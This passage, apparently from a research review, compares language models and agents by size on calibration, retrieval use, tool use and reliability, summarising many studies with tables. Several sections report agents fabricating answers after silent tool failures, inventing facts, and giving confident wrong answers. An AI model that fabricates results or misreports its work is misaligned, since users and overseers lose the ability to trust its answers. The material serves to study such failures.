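| gpt-oss-20b | 0.73 | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.66 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.47 | 0.56 |

For several models, the default wording was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. The instruction helped most of them, sometimes greatly. Much of the problem is therefore that models don't express doubt unless a prompt asks for it. The AUROC counts an abstention as zero confidence, so a high value may partly reflect a model's tendency to abstain rather than its wording.

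Readers would interpret the same phrase differently even if a model's internal confidence matched its accuracy perfectly. Tao and colleagues note that "I believe the answer is apple" could reasonably mean 30% or 70% confidence. Their data probably understate this variation, because the team discarded ratings more than one standard deviation from the average for each level of confidence, which left 12,762 of 50,000. Some of the discarded ratings were careless, but others may have come from people who read the phrase another way.

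Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, represent readers' disagreement about a phrase by giving it a probability distribution instead of a single number. They use the Beta distribution, Beta(α, β), which has a mean of α/(α + β). A larger sum α + β means that readers agree more closely. For example, Beta(2, 2) and Beta(20, 20) both have a mean of 50%, but the standard deviation of readers' interpretations is 22 percentage points for the first and 8 for the second.

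The method then rewrites an answer so that its wording fits the evidence. (The "retrieval" in the title is a search for phrases, not for documents.) In the version that worked best, it goes like this:

1. The model answers the question 20 times. If 15 answers have the same meaning, the distribution is Beta(15, 5), with a mean of 75%.
2. A formula fitted to questions with known answers corrects the mean. If answers with this much agreement are right only 55% of the time, the distribution becomes Beta(11, 9).
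3. The software looks up the five phrases whose distributions are closest to the corrected one.
4. A language model rewrites the answer using those phrases.

On questions about a supplied passage, this method reduced the calibration error of the wording by 59% on average across five models. It also worked better than telling the models to hedge. But the study used three small language models in place of human readers to judge the wording. Yeh and colleagues checked these models against the ratings from Tao and colleagues' study, but most of the disagreement between people had already been removed from those ratings. It is still unclear whether human readers would draw the right conclusions from the rewritten answers. Generating 20 answers to each question also takes a lot of computation.

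### Larger models and stated confidence

Larger models in a family are usually better calibrated, at least up to 14 billion parameters, but mostly because they are right more often. Shen tested eleven models from three families on multiple-choice questions, with no documents to search. These are the results for two of the families on the school science questions.

| | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
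| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 33.7% | 0.497 | 0.522 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 66.5% | 0.210 | 0.492 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 75.0% | 0.229 | 0.554 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 87.9% | 0.043 | 0.579 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 91.8% | 0.023 | 0.655 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 25.5% | 0.687 | 0.516 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.6% | 0.224 | 0.544 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 89.2% | 0.068 | 0.509 |

The median stated confidence was between 80% and 100% for every model on every test. A small model that is right a quarter of the time and a large one that is right nine times out of ten both state about 90% confidence, which happens to be accurate for the large one. How well stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones improved slowly with model size in the Qwen family and not at all in the Gemma family, where the 12B model's percentages were almost useless for finding its errors.

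Xuan and colleagues' agents show the same pattern with search. After ordinary search training, the 7B model had a lower ECE on Natural Questions than the 3B model (0.363 against 0.528). This appears to reflect its accuracy, which was 18 points higher, since its mean confidence was about the same. Its confidence was slightly worse at separating right answers from wrong ones (AUROC 0.563 against 0.600). On the 1,000 short factual questions, the larger model separated them better (0.776 against 0.702).

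Beyond this range, the results are less regular. In *Models in the Same Family are NOT Trust-Equivalent* (2025), the smaller models were severely overconfident in their stated percentages, while the 70-billion-parameter model was somewhat underconfident. Very large models may therefore state lower confidence, not just have higher accuracy. However, the study found no steady link between size and calibration. When the task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, the smaller models had a lower ECE but a worse Brier score. *Uncertainty Is Not a Safety Net for Clinical VQA* (2026) tested several ways of estimating confidence on questions about medical images and found no model family that improved steadily with size on both calibration and discrimination.

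Larger models had no advantage in Tao and colleagues' tests of confidence expressed in words. The instruction to hedge reduced the expected calibration error by 0.19 for gpt-oss-20b but by 0.03 for gpt-oss-120b. It helped both smaller versions of GPT-5 but had almost no effect on the full model. OpenAI hasn't published the sizes of the GPT-5 models, and differences in training could explain the result as well as size could.

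Weak discrimination limits what a company can do with stated confidence. Shen looked for a confidence cutoff below which a model would pass the question to a person instead of answering alone. The cutoff had to guarantee, with 95% confidence, that at most 20% of the answers the model gave alone would be wrong. Using 200 questions to set it, Shen found such a cutoff for only 3 of 22 combinations of model and test. Two were the larger Qwen models on the science questions, where the cutoff kept at least 93% of the answers and so made little difference. The third was Qwen2.5-14B on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The model could answer 43.6% of those questions alone, and 14.2% of these answers were wrong, compared with 21.5% without a cutoff. When Shen lowered the limit to 10%, no model met it on either test.

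## Can good retrieval or tools make up for a small model?

Larger models tend to be better calibrated, mostly because they are right more often. A company that can only afford a small model might hope to improve the model's accuracy by giving it better documents or tools.

Good retrieval might make up for a small model because the model's weights no longer have to store every fact it needs. A model holds only a few bits of factual knowledge per parameter, so a small one can't store most obscure facts. A document index can hold them, and correcting a fact there means replacing a document, which costs far less than retraining a model. The small model then only has to read the retrieved text, and small models have become much better at skills of that kind.

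*To Memorize or to Retrieve* (Singh, Yu and colleagues, 2026) traces the history of the idea that retrieval can make up for a small model. In 2020, kNN-LM improved a model's predictions by looking up similar stretches of text. RETRO (2022) showed that a model with a very large text store can match larger models without one, and Atlas (2022) showed that developers can update the text store without changing the model. Both built retrieval into training, whereas ordinary RAG adds search to a model that has already been trained, so it wasn't obvious that their results would hold for RAG.

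### More documents or a bigger model

In *Less LLM, More Documents*, Ning, Kong and colleagues (2025) measured the trade-off between model size and the amount of text searched in ordinary RAG. They divided 264 million web pages into 12 equal parts and let five Qwen3 models search between one and 12 of them. Each model read the eight best passages. The table shows how many parts a model needed to match the next larger model searching one part.

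| | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | WebQuestions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6B to match 1.7B | 6 | 10 | 9 |
| 1.7B to match 4B | 3 | 7 | 4 |
| 4B to match 8B | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 8B to match 14B | 2 | 2 | 1 |

Expanding the collection to two or three times as many pages helped the 4B model as much as doubling its parameters. The smallest model needed six to ten times as many pages. Expanding the collection beyond about five times its original size brought no clear gain.

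The comparison gives the smaller model more documents than the larger one, but a company with those documents can give them to either model. On Natural Questions, the 0.6B model's rate of exact answers was 15.8 percentage points lower than the 14B model's when both searched one part of the document collection, and 12.6 points lower when both searched all twelve parts. Searching more documents helped every model but narrowed the gap only a little.

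The gains came from retrieving the answer more often. To measure how well each model used the retrieved passages, Ning and colleagues took the questions it had missed without search, calculated the share it answered correctly with search, and divided that by the share of questions whose passages contained the answer. The ratio peaked near 42% for the 1.7B and 4B models and was lower for the 14B model. The 14B model can answer more questions without search, so the ones it misses are harder, but the researchers appear to have divided by the same figure for every model. Its lower ratio therefore doesn't show that it uses passages less well.

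Singh and colleagues trained their own models, with 30 million to 3 billion parameters, and found that the effect of size depends on the measure. Retrieval lowers a model's loss on the right answer, which means that the model gives that answer a higher probability. Their fitted formula for this gain is

gain = C × (N/10⁹)^−δ × (D/(10N))^−ζ × log(1 + ηR/10⁹)

where N is the number of parameters, D the number of tokens in the training text, R the number in the text store, and the other letters are fitted constants. On Natural Questions, δ is 0.604. With the same store and the same amount of training text per parameter, a model a tenth of the size therefore gains 10^0.604, or about four times, as much.

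However, accuracy on multiple-choice questions improved more in the larger models. Both results can be true. Suppose a passage raises the probability that a small model gives to the right option from 1% to 5%, and to a wrong option from 2% to 8%. The right option is now five times as likely, but the model still picks the wrong one.

For the models with at least 728 million parameters, retrieving text from their own training data gave 72 to 92% of the improvement they got from retrieving unseen text. Retrieval therefore seems to help largely by giving a model access again to text it has already processed, rather than by supplying new information.

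Facts can also be stored in extra parameters outside the core model. In *Pretraining with hierarchical memories* (2025), a model with 410 million parameters scored 41.6% on tests of specific knowledge with a Wikipedia search, 44.5% with a bank of learned memories and 45.7% with both.

### When the passage contains the answer

Pandey (2026) reports a much bleaker result in *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* Pandey tested models from 360 million to 8 billion parameters on questions from Natural Questions and HotpotQA. Each model first answered without passages, and Pandey sorted the questions by whether that model got them right. The models then answered again, either with passages from an ordinary embedding search or with a passage that contained the words of the answer. The table shows the share of exact answers on the 756 questions for which such a passage existed.

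| | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Missed without passages** | | | |
| Ordinary search | 4.6% | 6.2% | 8.0% |
| Passage containing the answer | 10.0% | 12.8% | 14.6% |
| **Right without passages** | | | |
| Ordinary search | 36.0% | 46.4% | 48.8% |
| Passage containing the answer | 43.0% | 54.4% | 58.4% |

Even with the answer in its input, the 7B model got only 14.6% of the questions it had missed right, and it got wrong 41.6% of those it had previously answered correctly. The 360M model scored zero throughout.

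The overall effect depends on how many questions the model could already answer:

net change = (share missed before × gain) − (share right before × loss)

The 7B model had missed 81.5% of the questions and got 18.5% right, which gives

- 0.815 × 8.0 − 0.185 × 51.2 = −3.0 points with ordinary search;
- 0.815 × 14.6 − 0.185 × 41.6 = +4.2 points with a passage containing the answer.

If the rates of gain and loss stayed the same, passages would help only a model that already knew less than gain / (gain + loss) of the answers. That limit is 14% for the ordinary search and 26% for passages that contain the answer. Pandey concludes that how small models use passages limits them more than what the search finds.

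### How much of this comes from the test

Sorting the questions by whether the model answered them correctly in a single earlier run sets its starting score at exactly 100% on one group and 0% on the other, so its score can only fall on the first group and rise on the second. Suppose a model always answers 10 of 100 questions correctly, has a 20% chance on another 40 and always gets the remaining 50 wrong. On average, it gets 18 right. If the run is repeated with nothing changed, it gets an average of 11.6 of those 18 right and 6.4 of the other 82, an apparent loss of 36% of the answers it had right and an apparent gain of 8% of those it had wrong.

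A model that always takes its most likely token would give the same answers to the same prompts, but any change to a prompt could still alter the answers it is uncertain about. A control run with reworded questions would show how much of the 41.6% comes from this effect. The net change doesn't have this problem, because it is accuracy with passages minus accuracy without them.

The scoring also accepts only the bare answer. Asked when the Eiffel Tower was built, the 3B model wrote that construction ran from 1887 to 1889, and got no credit because the expected answer was "1889". Counting such replies as correct raises the 7B model's figure from 14.6% to about 21%. Passages may also make models wordier, so some of the "lost" answers may have been correct but given in longer sentences.

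The biggest problem is that many of the passages probably contain the words of the answer without answering the question. Pandey's collection holds about 2% of English Wikipedia, yet for 75.6% of the questions it had a passage with the words of the answer. Even though articles repeat each other's facts, a sample that small should seldom include a passage that answers a given question. A passage about Danish football contains the word "Denmark" but doesn't show which country Jutland is in, so a model that replies "I cannot determine this from the context" is right. Such refusals made up 24% of the 7B model's failures. Pandey removed the 15% of passages that scored lowest and got almost the same results, but this check means little if most of the passages have the same flaw.

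The Qwen models and the 360M model ran with their weights compressed to 4 bits. Pandey also tested Llama-3.1-8B at 16 bits on 200 questions, and its accuracy fell from 24.0% without search to 17.5% with it. Compression therefore doesn't explain the harm from ordinary search. But this run didn't include passages chosen to contain the answer, so compression may have contributed to the 14.6%.

The results still support a narrower finding, that passages from a poor search can make a small model less accurate. The search was poor, since its top five passages contained the answer for only 16.3% of the questions. A prompt that allowed the 3B model to rely on its own knowledge barely helped. In a pilot test, the model got 12.5% right with that prompt, 12.0% with the standard one and 19.5% without any passages.

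### Small models that use their sources

Models of the same size do much better when the text clearly answers the question. In Poikarayil and colleagues' test, Qwen2.5-7B made no errors when the newest fact came with only unrelated statements. Before Damani and colleagues trained it, the same model got 39.7% of HotpotQA questions right, even with some of the needed passages missing.

*Models for minimalist RAG* (Subramanian, Gungor and Elango, 2026) reports that Qwen2.5-1.5B, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, gave exact answers to 51.4% of Natural Questions when it had context. This includes questions it could have answered without the context. Scores on the test may also depend more on using a particular answer format than on careful reading, because an old Pythia model with 1 billion parameters scored 66.9% on it but almost zero on questions that need several facts.

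The same researchers trained a Llama model with 1 billion parameters to answer from passages. It scored 81.8% on PopQA, a set of questions about obscure subjects, compared with 48.6% for an ordinary Llama model of that size. In a full test with search, its answers followed the passages more closely than the ordinary model's did but were correct less often.

Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues (2025), in *Even Small Reasoners Should Quote Their Sources*, trained two models, with 350 million and about 1 billion parameters, on 3 million examples of answering from sources. On HotpotQA, both did about as well as general models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Pandey suggests that RAG doesn't work at all below about 1 billion parameters, but the 350M model is a counterexample, so that limit probably reflects how the models were trained. The comparison may somewhat overstate the new models' performance,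 because Google's Gemma models generated much of their training data and another Gemma model graded the answers. The irrelevant passages in the tests were also often on unrelated topics, which makes them easier to ignore than the closely related but unhelpful passages that a real search returns.

Small models also search too little. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Search, Do not Guess*, let Qwen3 models decide when to search. The 1.7B model searched 1.72 times per question and the 32B model about three times, although the smaller model knows less. Copying the 32B model's behaviour helped only a little, partly because that model sometimes answers from memory, which a small model can't do reliably. The researchers then kept only the examples in which the large model had looked everything up.

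| HotpotQA score (word overlap with the right answer) | |
| --- | --- |
| Qwen3-1.7B, untrained | 42.3 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, trained on the 32B model's examples | 47.9 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, trained to always search | 57.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 58.2 |
| Qwen3-32B, untrained | 60.3 |

Pandey recommends that small models search only when they probably lack the answer. Liu and colleagues found that skipping searches hurt their trained small models. When the 1.7B models answered from memory only the 5% of queries they were most confident about, their scores fell by 4.8 to 9.0 points, while the 32B model's fell by 0.3. Pandey's advice suits a model that, when given retrieved text, gets wrong half the questions it could answer from memory, but a model that has learned to use evidence should search every time.

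Small models still have trouble reading the evidence they are given. Liu and colleagues took questions that the 32B model had answered correctly and gave the 1.7B model the same evidence. The 1.7B model answered 74.7% of them correctly and failed on the other quarter or so, even though the evidence had been enough for the larger model.

### Large models lose known answers too

Large models lose far fewer known answers when the search works well. In *When Iterative RAG Beats Ideal Evidence*, Astaraki, Arshi Saloot and colleagues (2026) gave eleven large models chemistry questions and let them search up to five times. On average, the models lost 6.7% of the answers they had got right without search, with rates from 2.7% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 14.1% for Mistral Large. These figures also rest on a single earlier run, so relying on one run doesn't always produce large losses. But model size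 may explain only part of the difference from Pandey's results, because the task was different and the scoring accepted synonyms.

Large models lose much more accuracy when the search can't confirm the answer. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) tested six large models on hard research questions, with four attempts at each. Without tools, they got 26.1% of the questions right in at least one attempt. With a search tool but none of the documents that support the answer, they got 6.2%. The score doesn't separate wrong answers from refusals, and a refusal may be reasonable when a search finds no support, but either way the user gets fewer right answers than with no tool.

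Larger models don't always use good evidence either. In *LiveBrowseComp*, agents that found supporting evidence used it less than a third of the time. In Astaraki and colleagues' experiment, 87.3% of the wrong answers came after the search had found the right evidence at some point. In *IRB* (2026), every model got some questions wrong even when it already knew the answer and the search had also found it.

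### Small agents with tools

Żywot, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?*, compared Qwen3-8B with Qwen3-32B on GAIA (tasks for assistants with tools), MuSiQue (questions that require combining several facts), GPQA (graduate-level science questions) and AIME (competition mathematics). The tools were web search, code execution and a file reader. In the "team" setup, one model plans and passes tasks to helper models, each with one tool.

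| Accuracy | GAIA | MuSiQue | GPQA | AIME |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Qwen3-8B** | | | | |
| No tools | 4.8% | 4.0% | 44.9% | 18.3% |
| Tools | 15.2% | 10.5% | 39.9% | 20.0% |
| Tools and reasoning | 21.8% | 13.0% | 45.5% | 40.0% |
| Team, planner reasons | 23.0% | 14.0% | 58.6% | 55.0% |
| **Qwen3-32B** | | | | |
| No tools | 9.1% | 7.5% | 53.5% | 21.7% |
| Reasoning, no tools | 11.5% | 9.0% | 61.1% | 45.0% |
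| Tools and reasoning | 23.0% | 15.0% | 60.1% | 45.0% |

On GAIA and MuSiQue, the 8B model with tools beat the 32B model without them, even when only the larger model reasoned before answering. These tasks need information that neither model has. One question is about the castle in the city where the performer of *Never Too Loud* was formed. Without tools, the 8B model guessed the Tower of London. After five searches, it identified the band as Danko Jones, from Toronto, and found Casa Loma.

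On GPQA, tools lowered the 8B model's accuracy from 44.9% to 39.9% and the 32B model's from 53.5% to 47.0%. With tools, the 8B model got about 10 fewer of the 198 questions right. Żywot and colleagues describe two ways tools did harm. In some cases, a search returned a wrong identifier and the model used it in a calculation, although it had the right one in its weights. In others, the search found nothing and the model replied that it had insufficient information, when it would have answered correctly from memory.

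Reasoning helped most in the model that made the plan. The team's GAIA score rose from 12.7% to 15.8% when only the helpers reasoned, and to 23.0% when only the planner did. With a reasoning planner, 1.7B helpers did as well as 8B helpers and almost as well as 32B helpers. Reasoning led the planner, for example, to check a guess before answering or to find another route when the tool it needed didn't exist. In some cases it also did harm, such as when the planner treated a source as inaccessible without trying it.

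The team's results on AIME and GPQA provide little evidence about tools, because once the planner used reasoning, the team made no tool calls on AIME and only five on GPQA. Without shared notes, the team's AIME accuracy fell from 55.0% to 36.7%, the same score as the 8B model with reasoning and no tools. The gain therefore seems to come from how the system organised its reasoning.

Small models trained as search agents have since done much better. On the text-only part of GAIA, the 4B agent in *LiteResearcher* (2026) scored 71.3%, level with Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 71.2%. *Nanbeige4.1-3B* (2026) reports 69.9% on GAIA for a general 3B model using tools.

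### Where retrieval pays off and where size does

Better retrieval helps most when a document states the answer and the model doesn't know it, as with questions about a company's contracts. *Do We Need Bigger Models for Science?* (2026) found that small models with suitable retrieval approach larger ones on questions that need answers with citations. A larger model is a poor substitute for missing evidence. In Astaraki and colleagues' study, the large models' accuracy fell from 77.9% when the search had covered every step of a question to 49.2% when it had missed at least one.

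A larger model helps more when the evidence is hard to combine or the question needs expert reasoning. On GPQA, moving from an 8B to a 32B model without tools or reasoning raised the score by 8.6 points, while giving the 8B model tools lowered its score by 5. *Do We Need Bigger Models for Science?* also found that size still matters for complex questions and unfamiliar fields, and that long, noisy search results hurt small models more. A broader search can therefore make a small model's answers worse if it brings in more irrelevant text.

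Large models used to be clearly better at long searches, but training is narrowing the gap. On BrowseComp-Plus, which needs many searches per question, Liu and colleagues' 1.7B model scored 10.0 after learning to always search, while the 32B model without that training scored 21.0. The 4B agent in *LiteResearcher* reached only 27.5% on the related BrowseComp. *LiteResearcher* attributes this partly to the difficulty small agents have with long inputs. Six months later, the 4B agent in *Glasseek* (2026) scored 49.0% on BrowseComp, beating a 27B agent, although the 9B version still trailed DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.2. Part of the large models' lead on such tests may also come from memory. One model in *LiveBrowseComp* answered 44.5% of BrowseComp questions without any tools, but memory would not give it this advantage on a company's private documents.

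A company can find out whether to improve its search or change its model by giving the small model the right passages by hand. In the contract example, those are clause 14.2 and the amendment, both with their dates. If the model then answers "thirty days", the company should improve the search. If it still answers "ninety", better search won't help, and the company needs a larger model or one with more suitable training.

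## Do larger models make fewer errors, or errors that are harder to see?

The number of errors users miss depends on how many wrong answers a model gives and what share of them users catch. If a larger model gives half as many wrong answers as a smaller one, but users catch 20% of them instead of 60%, users miss the same number from both.

Most experiments count wrong answers but don't measure what share of them users catch. That share is hard to compare fairly between models, because a better model gets the easy tasks right and its remaining errors are on hard tasks, where people find any wrong answer harder to recognise. A fair test would compare how often users catch errors on tasks that both models got wrong.

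An error can also make up a larger share of a model's failures while becoming rarer, so its share has to be multiplied by the failure rate to find how often it occurs. This is usually impossible for public reports of AI failures, because they rarely record how many tasks or tool calls the system handled (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026, *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*).

Even within one family, release date matters. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) tested whether models follow all ten slightly different versions of an instruction. Llama-3.3-70B scored 71.0, while the older Llama-3.1-70B, which is the same size, scored 57.1. Larger models usually did better, but Qwen3-14B beat Qwen3-32B.

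For agents, the harness can matter more than the model. In *When Agents Fail* (2026), Kimi K2.7 scored between 8.3 and 54.0 on one benchmark, depending on which of four harnesses ran it. Results from a single run can also be unreliable. *Beyond accuracy* ran twelve models three times each on a medical assessment task, and several that looked excellent in one run failed completely in another.

### Fifteen agents, five runs per task

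*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), a Princeton study presented at ICML, tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The oldest date from early 2024, and the newest include GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The agents attempted 165 GAIA tasks, which involve web browsing and files, and 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench. The researchers left out the other 24 airline tasks because earlier work had found errors in them.

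Each agent did every task five times, at temperature zero where the model allowed it. The researchers then repeated the tasks with reworded instructions, different data formats and deliberate tool faults.

| Property | Measure | Trend with model size |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Consistency | Whether the five runs agree in success or failure, in steps and in cost | Smaller models often equal or better |
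| Robustness | Accuracy under changed conditions, divided by normal accuracy | Generally improves |
| Calibration | Match between accuracy and the agent's own confidence rating after the task | Generally improves |
| Safety | How often an agent breaks a rule, and how seriously, as judged by GPT-4o | Generally improves |

The three companies don't publish these models' sizes, so "size" has to mean a model's tier in its company's lineup, such as Claude Haiku or Claude Opus. Of the 15 models, only Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro clearly belong to the same generation and differ in tier, so some of the apparent effect of size may come from newer training.

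The high scores for robustness to faults are weak evidence of how agents handle tool failures in practice. The study injected a fault into 20% of tool calls, but in its published code outline, the test software retries each failed call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of success. All three retries fail 10.5% of the time (0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3), so the agent would see a fault in only about 2% of calls. Only a tenth of the faults were truncated, malformed or empty replies. The agents' sensitivity to reworded instructions is more informative, because it varied widely between models.

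Better calibration did not always make individual errors easier to identify. On GAIA, recent models were no better than older models at giving lower confidence to the tasks they failed than to those they completed, and some were worse. On τ-bench this ability generally improved, but for most models, keeping only the most confident answers still worked no better than picking answers at random.

Accuracy rose steadily over the 24 months that the models span. Overall reliability rose moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. This measure combines consistency, robustness and predictability (the Brier score of the agents' confidence).

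### When constant failure counts as consistency

Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models are less consistent because they know more ways to solve a task. The scoring formula offers another explanation. If an agent succeeds on a task with probability p, the variance of its result is p(1 − p), which is at most 0.25. The study divides the variance by that maximum and subtracts the result from 1:

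consistency = 1 − p(1 − p)/0.25 = (2p − 1)²

An agent that always succeeds has a consistency score of 1, and so does one that always fails. Success rates of 90% and 10% both score 0.64, and a rate of 50% scores 0. A weak agent that improves from 10% to 50% on a task therefore sees its consistency score fall from 0.64 to 0.

The formula is meant to measure consistency separately from accuracy, which is reasonable because a company can plan around an agent that always fails on the same tasks. But it can make a weak model look more consistent than a strong one, as in this invented example.

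| 100 tasks | Small model | Large model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always solved | 30 | 60 |
| Solved half the time | 10 | 20 |
| Never solved | 60 | 20 |
| Average success | 35% | 70% |
| Consistency, all tasks | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Consistency, tasks solved at least sometimes | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The small model gets the higher score only because it has 60 tasks it can never solve. On the tasks each model can solve, the two are equally consistent. The formula also doesn't distinguish between different wrong answers, so an agent that fails in five different ways counts as perfectly consistent.

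Something similar happens in the real data on GAIA, where some models were more consistent on harder tasks. The researchers attribute this to low accuracy. The formula can't explain everything, though, because the study's overall consistency score also includes the agents' steps and costs. Restricting the scores to tasks that each model sometimes solves would show how much of the small models' advantage remains.

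### Random errors and repeated errors

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, looked only at the errors and asked how many are random. They split a model's error into bias, which is the same on every run, and variance, which changes between runs. For a task that a model solves with probability p, the average squared error is

1 − p = (1 − p)² + p(1 − p)

where the first term is the squared bias and the second the variance. The study's main measure is variance as a share of total error. In the invented example, the small model's total error is 65, of which 2.5 is variance, or 4%. The large model's total is 30, of which 5 is variance, or 17%. Its errors are more random, although it makes fewer than half as many.

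The researchers tested Qwen3 models of up to 32 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions, with at least 30 answers to each question. They ranked the questions by how long the 32B model reasoned about them, as a stand-in for difficulty. Larger models made fewer errors at every level of difficulty. On easy questions, the random share of the remaining error fell with size. On the hardest questions, that share stayed the same or rose, though the trend was noisy. It rose because bias fell faster than variance, the random part of the error. Reasoning length predicted the random share better than model size did.

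A user can often expose a random error by asking again, but not an error that the model makes every time. When the researchers averaged several answers from OpenAI's o4-mini, variance was inversely proportional to the number of answers, and bias stayed the same. The few errors that larger models make on easy questions may therefore be harder to catch by repetition than those of smaller models, while their errors on hard questions may be as easy to catch, or easier. Repetition is much less useful after an agent has already acted, for example by sending a payment.

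### Silent shares after a tool failure

Kaynar and colleagues tested agents with faulty tools. The silent share of these agents' failures is fabricated answers divided by all failures. For Llama-3.1-8B, it is 25.9 / (25.9 + 55.2), or 32%.

| | Runs that failed | Fabricated answers, of all runs | Silent share of failures | Share of stated answers that were wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 81% | 25.9% | 32% | 58% |
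| Llama-3.1-70B | 67% | 18.7% | 28% | 36% |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 32% | 5.5% | 17% | 8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37% | 19.0% | 51% | 23% |

Only the two Llama models can be compared to test the effect of size, because they come from the same release. DeepSeek-V4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were trained differently by other developers, and Anthropic doesn't publish Haiku's size.

The larger Llama model did better on every measure. It fabricated clearly less often, but the share of failures that were silent differed only slightly. With about 430 failures for one model and 350 for the other, a gap of that size would appear by chance about one time in five. In this pair, the larger model made fewer errors, and there is no sign that they were harder to see.

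Claude Haiku had the highest silent share of the four, but it fabricated about as often as Llama-3.1-70B. A definite answer from Haiku was less likely to mislead a user than one from either Llama model.

Checking tool results with software outside the model can reduce wrong answers far more than using a larger model. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) tested Llama 4 Scout and Llama 4 Maverick, which have about 109 and 400 billion parameters in total but use the same number per token. When tools failed without an error message, Scout gave wrong answers in 86.6% of cases and Maverick in 80.8%. Software that checked each tool result against conditions it should satisfy cut these rates to 2.1% and 0.5%. The check doesn't guarantee a right answer, though, and in a second benchmark with silent faults, Scout and Maverick completed only 39%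 and 46% of tasks with it.

### What newer agents get wrong

*MCP-Atlas* (Bandi, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on 1,000 tasks that require real online services and tools. Experts listed the facts a correct answer to each task should contain, and a model passed a task if its answer covered at least 75% of them. Pass rates ranged from 40.2% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 82.2% for Meta's Muse Spark.

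A language model picked the main cause of each failed task from eleven categories. Three developers' newer models differ sharply from their predecessors in two of these categories, "stopped early" and "faulty synthesis". "Stopped early" means that the agent answered before completing all the steps. "Faulty synthesis" means that it had the right data but combined them wrongly, for example by averaging the wrong column. Multiplying a category's share of a model's failures by the model's failure rate gives the number of such errors per 100 tasks.

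| | Stopped early: share of failures | Per 100 tasks | Faulty synthesis: share of failures | Per 100 tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36.3% | 8.4 | 8.7% | 2.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3.8% | 0.8 | 25.0% | 5.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.4% | 12.2 | 11.2% | 3.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3.6% | 0.9 | 19.8% | 4.9 |
| GLM-4.7 | 14.1% | 5.9 | 8.2% | 3.4 |
| GLM-5.1 | 3.8% | 0.9 | 22.5% | 5.5 |

Faulty synthesis became more common in absolute terms, not just as a share of failures. It increased less than early stopping decreased, so the two errors together became rarer. The two errors are probably connected, since an agent that stops halfway never combines its results.

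The change may still make errors harder to notice. An agent that stops early may leave half the question unanswered, which a reader can see, but an average of the wrong column looks like a complete answer. This is only a plausible guess, because Bandi and colleagues did not measure what readers notice.

The labels are also uncertain. Early stopping accounts for less than 4% of failures in all three newer models and for at least 11% in each of the other 17. These three also have the lowest shares of failures from choosing the wrong tool. Three developers may have made the same advance, or the labelling may have changed between batches of models. Such labels are not very reliable in any case. When Kaynar and colleagues had two language models sort 216 agent runs by type of behaviour, they agreed on only 67% of the runs. They agreed on 94% when they only had to check each answer against the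 known correct one.

Early stopping still caused 42.8% of failures by Gemini 3.1 Pro, a newer model with one of the highest pass rates.

These comparisons are between newer and older models. The closest comparison by size is between a lighter and a heavier model of the same generation, whose sizes are also unpublished. The table gives errors per 100 tasks.

| | All failures | Faulty synthesis | Invented facts | Answered without using a tool |
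| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 59.8 | 4.8 | 2.5 | 15.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.2 | 4.7 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 38.0 | 4.0 | 3.2 | 0.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 29.7 | 3.8 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 42.9 | 4.2 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21.8 | 1.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 43.3 | 5.6 | 1.2 | 2.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 29.4 | 3.3 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

Claude Haiku and Claude Opus make faulty synthesis errors at almost identical rates. These errors make up a larger share of Opus's failures (15.6%, compared with 8.0% for Haiku) because Haiku has many more failures of other kinds, such as answering from memory when the task required a tool. Users can't easily see faulty synthesis or answers from memory.

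The larger model invented facts less often in all four pairs. It also did no worse on faulty synthesis in any pair, and clearly better in two. These results don't support the idea that larger models within a generation make more errors that are hard to see.

Models of the same generation can differ in ways that an average hides. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) tested what agents do when a tool call times out and they can't tell whether the action went through. Reusing a valid key lets the agent repeat the request without carrying it out twice. GPT-5.6 Luna reused the valid key in 39 of 40 decisions when the prompt described a second, unnecessary key as an "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when it described that key as a "Candidate recovery key". GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra reused the valid key in all 40. Without knowing the three models' sizes, we can't attribute this difference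 to size, but it shows how a small change in wording could cause a duplicate payment.

### Answering where earlier models did not

The worry that larger models mislead people more goes back at least to *TruthfulQA* (2021). On its 817 questions, larger models tended to be less truthful. The best model, GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters, was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for people, and gave informative but false answers to the other 42%.

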